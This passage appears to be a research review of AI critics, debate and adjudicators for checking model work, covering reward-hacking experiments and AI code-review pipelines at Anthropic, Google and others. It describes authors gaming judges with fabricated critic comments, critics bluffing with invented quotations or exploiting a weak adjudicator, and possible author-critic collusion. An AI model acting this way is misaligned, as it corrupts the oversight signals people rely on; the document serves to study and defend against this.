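Elasky and colleagues present this case as one where the critic gave the adjudicator a check to carry out. The critic probably did help, since the adjudicator used the same limit, but only through reasoning that the speech was supposed to leave out. Their main puzzle example is similar. The critic noticed that the proposed grid contained two copies of the input, but dismissed the objection and agreed with the author. The adjudicator later failed the answer because of the two copies. The Qwen critic usually rejected wrong programs (about 73% of them), but the Claude Opus critic endorsed about half of the wrong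 grids. Both cases suggest letting a critic change its mind and having it report the objections it considered and dropped.

### A right verdict for the wrong reason

In one problem from the gpt-oss pair, the program must print the smallest number of grid points to block in order to isolate every point within distance $n$ of the origin from the points farther out. Moves go one step up, down, left or right. The author's program prints 1 when $n=0$ and otherwise four times the smallest power of two that is at least $n$. This matches the samples for $n=1$, 2 and 3, but for $n=4$ it prints 16 when the right answer is 20.

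The critic's report was one word, "DISAGREE". In its speeches, the critic then attacked a different program, which prints $4n$ and so gives 12 for $n=3$ and 0 for $n=0$. The adjudicator saw that the submitted code gives neither output and passed it with 99% confidence. It also tried $n=10$, but took the expected output from the author's own formula.

So the critic was right that the program was wrong, but it invented every fault it named. Training a verifier only on its verdicts would reward this behavior, which is the problem DeepSeek's meta-verifier was meant to fix. The adjudicator checked the critic's claims and correctly dismissed them, but then wrongly treated the bad objections as evidence that the program worked.

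In their summary of the case, Elasky and colleagues write that the program has no special rule for $n=0$ and that the adjudicator ignored a correct counterexample, but the code in the transcript does have that rule. This matters for the checking rates too, because a single AI reviewer produced them and no person checked a sample of its labels. The reviewer would have to be badly inconsistent to produce a fall from 67% to 16%, but the exact rates deserve little weight.

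If the other reports in that pair were as short as the bare "DISAGREE", they gave gpt-oss-20B nothing to check, which may be another reason it checked so little when it saw only a report.

### Extra speeches and extra computing

The speeches after the critic's report made almost no difference. In the three pairs that gained, the adjudicator gave the same verdict with and without them 94% to 99% of the time. They changed more verdicts in the smaller Qwen pair, where 104 went from fail to pass and 28 from pass to fail, but its score didn't improve. Khan et al. and Kenton et al. also found that extra rounds of debate didn't help.

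The author's chance to reply therefore added little to these reviews, although it is important in court. This may be partly because both sides wrote their speeches for each round at the same time, so neither could answer the other until the second round. Replies may also matter more when models train on the results.

The critic's report is also cheaper than consultancy or debate. For the larger Qwen pair, reviewing an existing answer cost about 1.6 cents with a single judge, 2.1 cents with a critic's report, 3.5 cents with consultancy and 5.9 cents with a full debate. Consultancy cost more than the report and did worse, so extra text alone doesn't explain the gain from the critic's report.

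Elasky and colleagues also tried adding a second consultant, which wrote and defended its own answer independently. In the larger Qwen pair, the score rose from 69.5 to 71.7, still far below debate's 83.3, and the rise could be chance. In the smaller pair, the score fell from 69.4 to 63.8. The researchers ran this test only on code and call it preliminary. A second consultant also differs from a second reading by the adjudicator, so a vote among several single judges might still do better for the same money.

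### A critic or a better judge?

The most useful control replaced the adjudicator in the larger Qwen pair with Qwen3.5-122B, which was already the author and critic. The table gives macro-F1 in points for both adjudicators, with the original prompt and the simpler one.

| Arrangement | 35B, original | 35B, simpler | 122B, original | 122B, simpler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 66.1 | 74.6 | 80.1 | 78.8 |
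| Consultancy | 69.2 | 77.4 | 80.5 | 82.0 |
| Critic's report | 84.6 | 84.7 | 84.7 | 84.6 |
| Full debate | 83.3 | 84.7 | 83.7 | 83.9 |

Using a stronger adjudicator with the original prompt cut debate's advantage over consultancy from 14.0 points to 3.3. Simplifying the prompt as well reduced the advantage to 1.9 points, which was no longer significant. Scores with a critic's report hardly changed, so most of the critic's apparent benefit had come from the original adjudicator's weakness.

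The weaker adjudicator with a critic's report still scored about four to six points higher than the stronger model as a single judge. This gain may come from the critic's instructions rather than from dividing the jobs. The critic's own verdicts, scored by the same formula, come to about 86 points, so the same model did better on the same programs with the critic's instructions than with either judge prompt. Perhaps those instructions led to more thorough checking. In the tree problem, for example, the critic traced five inputs, while the original judge prompt required only one.

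If the stronger model is allowed to decide, it is therefore worth trying alone first, with the instructions that make it the best critic, because a weaker adjudicator added no accuracy to its verdict on these tasks. If the weaker model must make the decision, as in research on overseeing more capable systems, one critic's report is worth adding, but the speeches are not. If the two models judge about equally well, the critic may add nothing. Elasky and colleagues suggest measuring the difference on a small set of labelled work before using a critic. This would also show whether the critic could do the whole job.

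The labels have to be reliable for that to work. In an earlier experiment on BigCodeBench, another set of programming tasks, the false acceptance rate was 90% with debate and 30% with a single judge. The team blames the benchmark, because some of its tests contradict the written instructions, so a program can follow the instructions and still count as wrong. When they later examined all 1,140 tasks, they flagged problems in 646. Their explanation is plausible, but it means the gains come from tasks they chose partly for having clear right answers.

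The case for keeping the decision with a weaker model depends on what happens when the critic can't be trusted. These critics had no incentive to deceive the adjudicator, and most of their errors were missed faults. An adjudicator whose accuracy follows the critic's this closely might also follow a critic that had learned to mislead it.

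## Training an author and a critic against a fixed adjudicator

Elasky and colleagues tested critics that had not been trained on the adjudicator's verdicts and so had no chance to learn what misleads it. When developers do train models with an AI judge's verdicts as rewards, the author learns to produce more of whatever the judge passes. That may mean more right answers, or more wrong answers that the judge can't recognize. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a model raises its score without doing the task better.

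A judge's error rate in a one-off test is therefore a poor guide to its error rate during training. A judge that wrongly passes one bad solution in ten in the test may later pass most of the bad solutions it sees, because the author has stopped writing the kinds it catches.

### How an author learns a judge's mistakes

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small Qwen2.5 models on grade-school math problems, using a fixed AI judge's verdicts as the reward. The judge saw each problem and solution but not the reference answer. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The author model correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28, but added them up to 31 instead of 41. The strongest judge in the main tests gave this solution 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1.

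The table shows results for the smaller of two authors after 150 training steps. All figures are percentages of 200 problems held back from training.

| Judge (billions of parameters) | Accepted before | Accepted after | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 (1) | 62 | 100 | 33 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5) | 68 | 100 | 33 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5 (3) | 57 | 91 | 33 | 25 |
| Qwen2.5 (7) | 47 | 58 | 33 | 33 |

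The smallest judge ended up accepting nearly all of the author's answers, though almost none were right. Training this author on the known answers did not clearly help either, so the judges explain why it got worse but not why it failed to improve. The larger author gained about five points from training on known answers but showed no clear gain with any judge.

A judge's mistakes may also be easier to learn than mathematics. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton and colleagues found that rewards from an AI judge carried over to new problems better than rewards from known answers did. They suggest that a judge has much the same weaknesses from one problem to the next, so the same trick keeps working, while each problem may need different mathematics.

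### One model as both author and critic

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether a critic could prevent reward hacking. An earlier paper, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), had trained debaters to argue about stories that the judge could see only in quotations. The new experiment used competition math problems and gave the adjudicator the full problem and solution. The researchers reserved the known answers for measuring results.

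One model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family wrote the solutions and, under a different prompt, the critiques. The adjudicator was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed. It could solve about 67% of the test problems on its own. The author started slightly below that rate and soon passed it.

The adjudicator voted eight times on whether each solution's final answer was right. The author's reward $r$ was the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's was $1-r$. If six of the eight votes favor the author, it earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25. If a stronger objection turns two of those six votes against the author, each earns 0.5, whether the objection is true or invented.

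Developers would keep only the author's first answer when they deploy the model. In a post about the work, Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a highly motivated defense attorney, who argues the client's case regardless of guilt. They would accept a critic that lies, as long as the author learns to write correct solutions. Such a critic would be unsuitable for reviewing a finished proof, because a false objection can get a correct proof rejected.

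### Rising scores and falling accuracy

The researchers tracked the adjudicator's performance using the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC), the correlation between its verdicts and the truth. The MCC is 1 if every verdict is right, 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 if every verdict is wrong.

Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right, and a judge passes 63 of those and 9 of the 30 wrong ones. Its MCC is 0.61. If the author then learns to make its wrong solutions more convincing, the judge might pass 67 of the right solutions and 27 of the wrong ones. The pass rate rises from 72% to 94% even though no more solutions are right, and the MCC falls to 0.11.

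Kenton and colleagues saw this pattern when they trained the author with a single judge. The author's reward kept rising, while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The author began adding imagined comments from the judge or a critic to its solutions, and about 90% of solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. The judge's evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

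One of these solutions concerned a puzzle about a boss and a secretary. During the day, the boss adds letters 1 to 9, in order, to the top of the secretary's pile, and the secretary always types the top letter. The secretary has typed letter 8 by lunch, and the task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The author reasoned that any of letters 1 to 7 might remain, assumed that letter 9 would come first after lunch, and answered $2^7 = 128$.

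But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive later in the afternoon. If $k$ of the first seven letters remain, there are $k+2$ possible orders instead of one, so the right total is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{7}\binom{7}{k}(k+2) = 704.$$

In its solution, the author wrote that the critic couldn't find any flaws and that this was an easy win. The judge repeated the author's reasoning and passed the answer.

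With a critic, the adjudicator's MCC held steady for much longer, and the author's accuracy leveled off instead of falling. In one case, the author calculated a lower limit for a quantity and assumed the quantity could reach it. The critic pointed out that at this limit an equation would have only one real solution, but the problem needed three. The adjudicator checked the point and rejected the answer. In another, the critic made up an objection to a sound solution, and the adjudicator worked through it and dismissed it.

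### Why a two-point gain might matter

The author's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% with a single judge and 77.3% when it trained on known answers. Kenton and colleagues express the improvement as a share of the gap between the single judge and the known answers:

$$\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} \approx 45\%.$$

The percentage sounds more impressive than the two-point gain it is based on. The paper gives a 99.87% probability that the critic really raised peak accuracy, but acknowledges that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The 77.3% also comes from a single training run.

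The researchers care more about stability than the higher peak. Developers need AI judges mostly for tasks where they have no answer key, so they can't tell when accuracy peaks and stop training there. A method that stays near its best is therefore more useful than one that briefly reaches a similar level and then collapses.

Part of that stability may come from slower training. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only about half of each batch trained the author's solutions. Either change could delay reward hacking even if the critic had no effect. However, the author seems to have stopped improving about 40% of the way through training, and its accuracy did not collapse afterwards. The right control would be to train the author alone at the same slower pace.

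Simpler changes to the single-judge setup did not work. When the judge chose between two solutions instead of ruling on one, the author learned to exploit it even faster. When the author had to write short, numbered steps, its accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly.

Debate training also overcame an instruction to cheat. When the researchers told the author to write convincing solutions with wrong answers, it obeyed at first, then learned to solve the problems properly and reached about the same peak accuracy as before. Training with the single judge produced a similar recovery, followed by the usual reward hacking. This is a mild test, because a habit from earlier training may be much harder to overcome than an instruction in a prompt.

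### When the critic learns to exploit the adjudicator

A critic rewarded for winning votes has the same reason to mislead as the author. In preliminary runs without a word limit, critiques grew longer until the critic won almost every time, because the adjudicator favored length over substance. The author's accuracy collapsed. The researchers then penalized critiques that exceeded a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, which stabilized training. They think debate training will probably lead players to hack the adjudicator by default unless some rule restrains them.

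A word limit also restricts honest critics. Refuting the ant proof's false claim takes only a few words and three rectangles, but explaining a subtle error in a long derivation may take more than 150 words.

Instructing the critic to be honest did not restrain it. One prompt instructed it to confirm correct solutions and raise only errors that changed the answer, while another instructed it to give the strongest evidence against the author. The critic behaved the same way under both prompts, often conceding early in training but rarely by the end. Some of its objections identified real gaps, while others were quibbles about the wording of the problem. The quibbles sometimes won a few votes but seldom a majority.

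The critic behaved worse when the researchers weakened the adjudicator by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. The critic then relied mostly on bluffs, including made-up quotations from the solution, and the adjudicator often accepted them.

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) compared AI judges that wrote a critique before their verdict with judges that gave the verdict first. Training with verdict-first judges produced the best models in 12 of 16 settings. This may be because a weaker judge's inaccurate critique sways its own verdict. An adjudicator has to read the critic's report before it decides, so it can't avoid this risk by giving its verdict first, and a critic rewarded for winning votes has a reason to exploit it.

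### Letting the author reply during training

With the weakened adjudicator, MCC held up best when the author could reply to the critique, less well with a critique alone, and worst with neither. The author's accuracy followed the same order. Training with replies against the weakened adjudicator produced an author almost as accurate as training with critiques alone against the standard one.

In one example, the critic found no error but urged the adjudicator to examine the author's calculus closely. The author replied that the derivative was standard and explained how it supported the argument, and the adjudicator correctly passed the solution. Replies could therefore keep the adjudicator from rejecting correct work over a vague criticism. But the author's replies also became more emphatic and accusatory during training, so it was learning to persuade as well as to explain.

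In preliminary tests, replies did not help the standard adjudicator. Elasky and colleagues likewise found little benefit from extra speeches without training. A reply may be worth adding mainly when the adjudicator is too weak to test objections itself.

### A critic that knows the answer but can't persuade

Kenton and colleagues also trained a critic with known answers while keeping the author fixed. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well when they rewarded it for its own verdicts, but improved only slowly when they rewarded it for bringing the adjudicator to the right verdict.

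A critic that was good at finding faults did not easily learn to improve the adjudicator's decisions. One possible reason is that the second task includes defending right solutions as well as attacking wrong ones, which is not quite the critic's usual job. The adjudicator may also have been too hard to persuade, or its votes too erratic for the critic to learn from. In Elasky and colleagues' successful pairs, by contrast, the adjudicator came close to matching the critic's accuracy without any training.

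Debate training also requires both sides to be trying to win, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge in their post. If an author and a critic already shared an aim that their developers did not want, they could cooperate to fool the adjudicator. The researchers hope to start with models that don't cooperate in this way and use competition to keep them from learning to.

### Better solutions from a worse adjudicator

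Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar experiment with a more troubling result. A Qwen3 model was trained as both author and critic on competition math, also with a weaker adjudicator. The author became more accurate, but the critic learned to attack correct solutions for spurious reasons, and the adjudicator rejected more and more correct answers. In a longer version, the critic learned to endorse a solution at first and attack it in the final turn, when the author could no longer reply.

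The author could still improve because training compares several solutions to the same problem. It needs right solutions to earn more than wrong ones, even if both earn little. Suppose the adjudicator can end up in any of these states:

| State of the adjudicator | Right solutions passed | Wrong solutions passed |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 40% |
| After the critic learns to exploit it | 30% | 5% |
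| After the author learns to exploit it | 95% | 90% |

In the second state, the adjudicator rejects 70% of correct solutions, but a correct solution still earns six times as much reward on average as a wrong one. In the third state, a correct solution earns barely more than a wrong one. A critic that exploits the adjudicator can therefore damage the author's training less than an author that exploits it. But if the critic wins every time, the author gets no reward to learn from. An adjudicator in the second state is also useless for checking finished work, so a better author is not evidence of a better review process.

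Kenton and colleagues attribute the different results partly to the difficulty of the tasks. The Qwen3 model could already solve most of its problems and judge most solutions, and they think this is why the other research team limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens. Gemini had more left to learn in both roles.

The Qwen3 researchers think the critic took over because the reward never favors an honest critic and because the critic has the advantage of speaking last. Kenton and colleagues' basic design has both features, yet its critic did not take over. Its short word limits and an adjudicator that reasoned carefully probably helped, but nobody has varied these differences one at a time.

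### Does the critic have to learn?

In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary tests, adding a fixed critic did no better than training with a single judge. They concluded that the critic has to train alongside the author. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment found instead that an ordinary critic helped and that improving it made almost no difference.

Arcadia Alignment did not train any models. It had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 answers to each question and 50 critiques of each answer, and a weaker model then scored every combination. Choosing the answers with the best scores imitates an author that has learned to win, and choosing the most damaging critiques does the same for the critic. In the ideal version, an answer $a$ is worth its score against the strongest critique $c$,

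$$V(a) = \min_c J(a,c),$$

where $J$ is the adjudicator's estimate that the answer is right. The author picks the answer with the highest $V$.

A stronger critic matters only if it changes which answer scores highest. Suppose a right answer scores 0.8 against an average critique and 0.6 against the strongest, while a wrong answer scores 0.5 and 0.1. The strongest critique lowers the wrong answer's score by twice as much, but the author would have picked the right answer even with the average critique.

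The tests covered 28 programming problems, grid puzzles and proofs in Lean. On the programming problems, choosing the answers that a single judge liked best lowered accuracy, and adding an ordinary critic reversed this. Choosing stronger critiques brought no significant further gain on any of the three tasks. The author's replies helped on programming and puzzles but hurt on Lean proofs, where giving the author more thinking tokens worked better than debate.

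In a follow-up analysis, averaging the adjudicator's scores over several ordinary critiques helped a lot, but picking the most damaging critique added little, except on programming problems where the author could reply. Much of the gain from having many critiques may therefore come from reducing noise in the score, which doesn't require a more adversarial critic.

One of the study's examples shows that a more persuasive critique can be only partly right. A program had to calculate the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point of a branching diagram. Its formula gives 6 for a diagram with a center point connected to two others. A weaker critique also calculated 6 and found no counterexample. A stronger one gave 4 as the right answer, and the adjudicator's estimate that the program was correct fell from 59% to zero.

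The right answer is 5. The first step always reaches one of the outer points, and getting from there to the other outer point takes four more steps on average. So the stronger critique found an input that breaks the program but gave the wrong answer for it. Arcadia Alignment presents this as a successfully computed counterexample. The verdict was right, but an adjudicator that checked the arithmetic would have found a mistake in the critique too.

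The two teams' results may be compatible. A fixed critic and a fixed adjudicator together amount to another fixed judge, and an author that trains against them for long enough could learn the mistakes they share. Choosing the best of about ten existing answers puts much less pressure on them and can't teach the author a trick that works across many questions. Arcadia Alignment suggests a stronger critic might start to matter once the author has learned to exploit an ordinary one, and adds that its estimates are too noisy to rule out small benefits. Kenton and colleagues' evidence against fixed critics is also thin, because it comes from preliminary runs they describe in one sentence.

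Another approach rewards the critic for real faults instead of votes. In *RLAC* (2025), the author and the critic train together, and the critic has to name a specific requirement that the work probably violates. An external validator then checks whether the work violates it, and the result is used to train both models. If the validator is accurate, the critic earns nothing for an invented fault, much as DeepSeek's meta-verifier withheld rewards for made-up errors.

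Competition may not help even when the critic's claims are checked. *Does the Competitive Component of Adversarial Self-Play Improve Legal Reasoning?* (2026) trained a model to write legal arguments that could survive an opponent's rebuttal. A program checked the authorities both sides cited, so neither could win with a fabricated one. The paper reports a negative result for the competitive part of the training.

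## AI code review in which some agents find bugs and others confirm them

Software teams already use AI critics and validators on the code they ship. Anthropic's *How the Claude Code team does code review* (2026), by Qing Wang, Addy Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt, describes one such process in detail, used by the team that builds the company's coding agent, Claude Code. Claude writes about 90% of the team's code, which is too much for people to read line by line, so the team moved most of the reading to AI agents. The team wants most changes to be merged into the shared code with at most one person involved, who can be the engineer who asked for the change.

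### One change from draft to release

Suppose an engineer asks Claude to make a program retry a refund when the payment company is slow to respond. Claude's code has a bug that makes the program count the refund twice if the first request succeeded but the confirmation arrived late.

Claude first runs the tests, builds the program and runs a linter, which looks for common coding mistakes. Everything passes because no test simulates a late confirmation. A property test, one of the kinds Osmani recommends in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* (2026), might have caught the bug. It checks a general rule, such as that no customer gets back more than they paid, on many generated cases. After these checks, a second agent reads the changed lines in a new session.

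If that agent misses the bug too, the engineer opens a *pull request*, a proposal to merge the change. Several agents then search it for bugs in parallel. Suppose one reports the double refund and another wrongly claims that the refund could be negative. Other agents, called verifiers, vote on each report. If they judge correctly, they confirm the first report and reject the second, and the double refund blocks the merge until someone resolves it.

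A classifier also estimates how risky the change is and sets the number of human approvals required at zero, one or two. An agent's approval never counts as a human one. Some parts of the code always need a person. According to *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a developer's commentary on Anthropic's process, these include billing, the software that updates Claude Code, and the files that control the automatic checks.

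| Stage | Who looks for problems | What happens to a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Before the pull request | Claude, by running tests, and a second agent | Claude can fix it before anyone else looks |
| Required checks | Ordinary programs that test and build the code | Any failure blocks the merge |
| Code review | Several agents in parallel | Verifiers vote on it, and it blocks the merge if it survives |
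| Security review | Claude, in a separate pass | It blocks the merge while it remains open |
| Approval | Zero, one or two people, depending on the risk | A required approver can refuse |
| Merge queue | The checks again, on the latest shared code | The change needs another fix |
| Release | Anthropic employees first, then gradually more users | The team switches the feature off, fixes it or undoes the change |

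The bug-finding agents are critics and the verifiers are validators. As in OSVerify, the system for checking proofs, a fixed rule turns confirmed faults into a decision. But the verifiers can do more than reread the work. In Anthropic's commercial version, the verification step checks each reported bug against the code's behavior, according to the documentation, *Code Review*. People decide whether to accept the whole change, so they can also reject it for a reason that no agent raised.

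### A real bug can still be the wrong reason to block a change

In code review, confirming a reported bug also means checking whether the change under review caused it. An agent that reads the surrounding code will find old bugs, and delaying an unrelated change does not fix them. Anthropic's product therefore labels each finding as important, minor or pre-existing.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one reviewer used by the Claude Code team spent most of its effort on code that predated the change. One pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight. According to paddo, the reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change.

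Review can continue indefinitely even when the reported bugs are real, because each fix adds code that may contain new bugs, and another search may find bugs that the last one missed. In one of paddo's projects, which had no limit on review rounds, each round on a large change found more refund bugs. Many were real, and some may have come from the previous round's fixes. Capping the number of rounds is a crude remedy because it stops the review whether or not serious bugs remain, but needing many rounds is a sign that the design of the change may be wrong.

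### Who may approve the change

Anthropic's customers don't get the team's rules automatically. By default, the review product's findings neither approve nor block a change. A review that crashes or times out doesn't block anything either, so customers who want to block merges based on the findings also have to check that the review finished.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026) announced a fuller separation in November. One agent reviews a pull request. A second fixes failed checks and responds to reviewers, but Anthropic designed it not to approve or merge anything. A third decides whether to approve the change under a written policy, which can take the first agent's findings into account. Anthropic recommends that most customers first run the approving agent without giving its decisions any effect, to see whether they agree with them.

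The code-hosting platform's settings can undo this separation. GitHub lets a team require a certain number of approvals before a merge, but a training course from Anthropic warns that GitHub can count a bot's approval toward that number. A team that believes it requires a person's approval may be relying on an AI agent's. The course recommends requiring approval from the code's designated owners instead.

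Another safeguard protects the instructions that reviewers follow. The command that opens and maintains a pull request normally includes all the author's unfinished changes, but it leaves out changes to files that set rules for Claude or for the automatic checks (Osmani, *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code*, 2026). A person has to add those by hand, which makes it harder for an author agent to weaken the review of its own work.

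### What the team's results can show

Qing Wang and colleagues track incidents and reverts, which are merged changes that are later undone, to make sure that people don't save time in review only to spend more on repairs. From June to September 2026, the number of changes the Claude Code team merged more than doubled, while the share it later reverted fell by more than 40%.

The two published figures don't show that the code contained fewer bugs. Suppose the team merged 1,000 changes in June and reverted 50 of them, or 5%. If it merged 2,000 in September and reverted 60, or 3%, the share fell by 40% even though the number of reverts rose. Or suppose its agents did the same work as in June, with the same 50 bugs, but split every change into two smaller ones. Then 50 of 2,000 changes would need reverting, and the share would halve without any improvement in the code. We can't tell from the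 published figures whether the team split its changes.

Other parts of the process also affected how likely a revert was. The team puts many new features behind *flags*, switches that turn a feature off without removing its code. A bug that someone handles with a flag or a further fix doesn't count as a revert. The team also invested in testing and fast recovery, and a better model writing the code would have made reverts less likely too. When Anthropic repeated the results in November, it described Claude's review as one layer of a broader process.

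Reverts are a particularly poor measure of what the verifiers contribute, because verifiers' votes can only remove findings. If the bug-finding agents stay the same, adding verifiers can't directly stop more bad changes from merging, and may let some through by dismissing real bugs. The direct benefit is fewer false alarms, and fewer sound changes held up by them. Verifiers could reduce reverts only indirectly, for example by making it practical for the bug-finding agents to report more bugs they are unsure of, or by giving engineers more reason to take the remaining reports seriously.

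The first of these is possible because the review has a setting for how much to report. Osmani explains that at low effort it shows only its highest-confidence findings, and at higher effort it adds some less certain ones. CriticGPT had a similar setting for caution.

Anthropic launched its code review product in March 2026 and said in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) that it was modeled on the company's internal system. According to a summary on daily.dev, a news site for developers, the system raised the share of Anthropic's pull requests that received substantive comments from 16% to 54%. Engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect.

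That is a very low rate of false alarms, but the true rate is probably higher, since a busy engineer may ignore a bad comment without marking it. The figure also covers only the findings that survived verification. To know what the verifiers added, we would need the error rate before they voted and the number of real bugs they rejected.

According to paddo, the team turns every past incident into a test case and keeps a change to the reviewer's prompts, tools or model only if the score goes up. The team could run those cases with and without the vote to measure how many real bugs the verifiers dismiss. To measure the vote's benefit, it would also need a set of code changes without bugs, so that it could count the false alarms the vote removes.

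### Every reviewer is Claude

The agents that look for bugs, vote on them and check security all run on Claude, which also writes most of the code. Paddo objects that votes from one model aren't independent, so if Claude has a blind spot, five copies of Claude will share it.

Paddo supports this with tests that replay real changes from a working codebase. On one change, Claude Opus failed the same two tests in all four runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol left out the same instruction to users in four runs at four levels of effort, a mistake that Claude Sonnet didn't make once in 80 runs. The models made these mistakes while writing code, and a model may notice in review what it gets wrong when writing. Still, they are good examples of errors that rerunning the same model doesn't remove.

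Paddo has a second model, such as OpenAI's Codex, Grok or Gemini, review changes after Claude does. Claude then checks each of the second model's findings against the code and discards the false ones. In logs from September 20 to October 27, 2026, paddo found 51 second-model reviews of changes that Claude had already reviewed. In 45 of them, the second model reported at least one bug that held up when Claude checked it, and in 29 it reported a serious one. One bug made the program count a refund twice after a payment company timed out. Codex and Grok each found it separately. Another bug let one user read another user's files.

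These results are a good reason to try a second model, but weak evidence that it needs to come from a different family. Some of the 51 reviews covered the same change. The 44 serious bugs came from only about ten changes, and one large change accounts for 12 of the 29 reviews that found a serious bug. Some code changed between the two reviews, so Claude never had a chance to catch some of the bugs. Paddo, who calls the result "a signal, not a benchmark", ran the Claude reviews at medium effort and had a small AI model do the counting, with only spot checks.

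The most important gap is the lack of a comparison with a second Claude review. A second Claude review would also have found some bugs the first one missed, because two searches by the same model rarely find exactly the same things. A fair test would give the same unchanged code to a second Claude review and to a review by another model at the same cost. Someone who didn't know which model wrote each report would then check the findings.

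Song's experiment with planted errors came closer to this, but its mixed pair did not clearly beat two reviews by the better model. Neither that result nor paddo's log rules out a benefit from mixing model families, and the general measurements of correlated errors give some reason to expect one.

The log is more informative about the confirming step. Claude rejected about a quarter of the second model's findings. Without that check, the author would have spent time on bugs that weren't there and might have broken working code trying to fix them. Claude also confirmed many bugs it had missed in its own review, which fits the idea that checking a specific fault is easier than finding it.

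The log counts a bug report as correct only if Claude accepts it. If Claude fails to see why something is a bug, it may dismiss a correct report, which the log will then count as a false alarm. Having another company's model search for bugs keeps Claude's blind spots from limiting the search, but they can still affect the decision. When Claude rejects a serious report, a test that tries to trigger the bug would be a better check than another opinion from Claude.

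Other developers use similar arrangements. In *My Robot Army* (2026), Conor Bronsdon recommends getting a review from a second model family and requiring evidence for every finding. A workflow on alexop.dev has a stronger model try to refute each finding in isolation. Customers using Anthropic's system can also add another company's review bot, and Claude treats the bot's comments as claims to check against the code, much as paddo's setup does.

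### Google's critic sends the work back

Google's coding agent, Jules, uses a critic differently. Korevec, Hassen and Zhang (2025), in *Meet Jules’ sharpest critic and most valuable ally*, described the first version in August 2025. After Jules writes a change, the critic reads the finished code and its description in a single pass. The critic reports problems to Jules but doesn't fix them. Jules revises the code, and the critic can then review it again. This continues until the critic has no more objections, and the user sees the result only after that.

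The announcement's examples of what the critic might catch include code that passes every test but fails on other inputs, a change that silently drops a required field, and correct code that runs more slowly than it needs to. The last complaint can be true but unimportant, since a slow method may be fine for a list of ten items.

In Jules, no separate agent decides whether the critic's complaint is real or serious. The agent that wrote the code judges objections to its own work. If it gives in too easily, it may rewrite sound code to satisfy a mistaken critic, as some models replaced right answers with wrong ones when asked to review themselves. If it resists a valid objection, the critic can repeat it. The critic has some of an adjudicator's power because it can keep sending the work back, but the user still decides whether to accept the final version.

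This arrangement suits an early draft, where an unnecessary revision takes little work and nobody else has spent time on the code. Anthropic's process has a similar stage, in which a second agent reads the change before the pull request exists, but it later adds another search that uses verifiers and can block a merge. Google's announcement reports no error rates, so we can't tell how often its critic was right, and Google advises users to review the code themselves.

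### How companies divide the work

In a survey that the publisher LeadDev released in November 2026, 47% of respondents said their organizations rely on AI coding agents to review code that those agents wrote (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). The survey covered 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, of whom 325 answered every question. Even if the respondents had been a random sample of the industry, the 47% would have a margin of error of about five points.

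CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review and benefits if people believe review is a bottleneck. In the survey, 45% of respondents called review the biggest bottleneck in their work. The sponsorship doesn't make the answers false, but it is a reason to be careful with small differences and with the choice of questions.

The 47% also covers very different arrangements. It would include an agent that rereads its own code in the same conversation, and it might include Anthropic's process, which uses new sessions, parallel searches and votes. The share of these organizations that use the simple self-review that did badly in experiments may therefore be lower than 47%.

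In the survey, 82% of respondents said developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before it merges. 74% said a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool reports, so in most of these organizations the validator is a human. But 58% said reviewers understand what the code is meant to do without following every detail, and another 11% said reviewers mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. A person who reads that lightly can confirm a specific bug that an AI critic points out, but is unlikely to notice one the critic missed.

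Data on teams' actual behavior suggest that some code now gets no review. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* (2026) cites a Faros AI analysis of 22,000 developers, in which the number of changes merged without review rose by 31.3% as teams went from low to high use of AI. Osmani adds that Faros, like CodeRabbit, sells products in this market.

Few organizations could tell whether using separate agents to find and confirm bugs helps them. In the LeadDev survey, only 22% of respondents said their organizations track bugs that reach users, and 24% said theirs track no measure of code review.

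## A production system in which fixed checks outrank the AI judge

In Anthropic's code review, AI verifiers decide which reported bugs can block a change. In PROCTOR, which Vansh Wahi describes in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, the AI judge has less authority. It can reject a change, but its approval can't override a failed fixed check.

PROCTOR rewrites the instructions of AI systems that review contracts, check documents against company policy and rate code. The work under review is a proposed change to those instructions, so a bad decision can affect every document the system reads afterwards.

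### Who may do what

Suppose a contract-review system keeps missing clauses that renew a contract automatically. Four AI agents deal with the problem:

- The *diagnoser* reads the failed test cases and explains what went wrong. It may not suggest new wording, in case it invents an explanation to justify an edit it already favors.
- The *drafter* writes a small change to the instructions.
- The *grader* reads the change and approves or rejects it. It considers whether the new wording is general, concise and possible to follow.
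- The *orchestrator* runs the tests and the fixed checks. No other agent can apply a change.

PROCTOR calls the diagnoser a critic, but the diagnoser looks for faults in the current instructions, not in the proposed change. The drafter writes the change, and a single grader judges it. PROCTOR therefore separates judging a change from the power to apply it, but it doesn't split the judging between a critic and an adjudicator.

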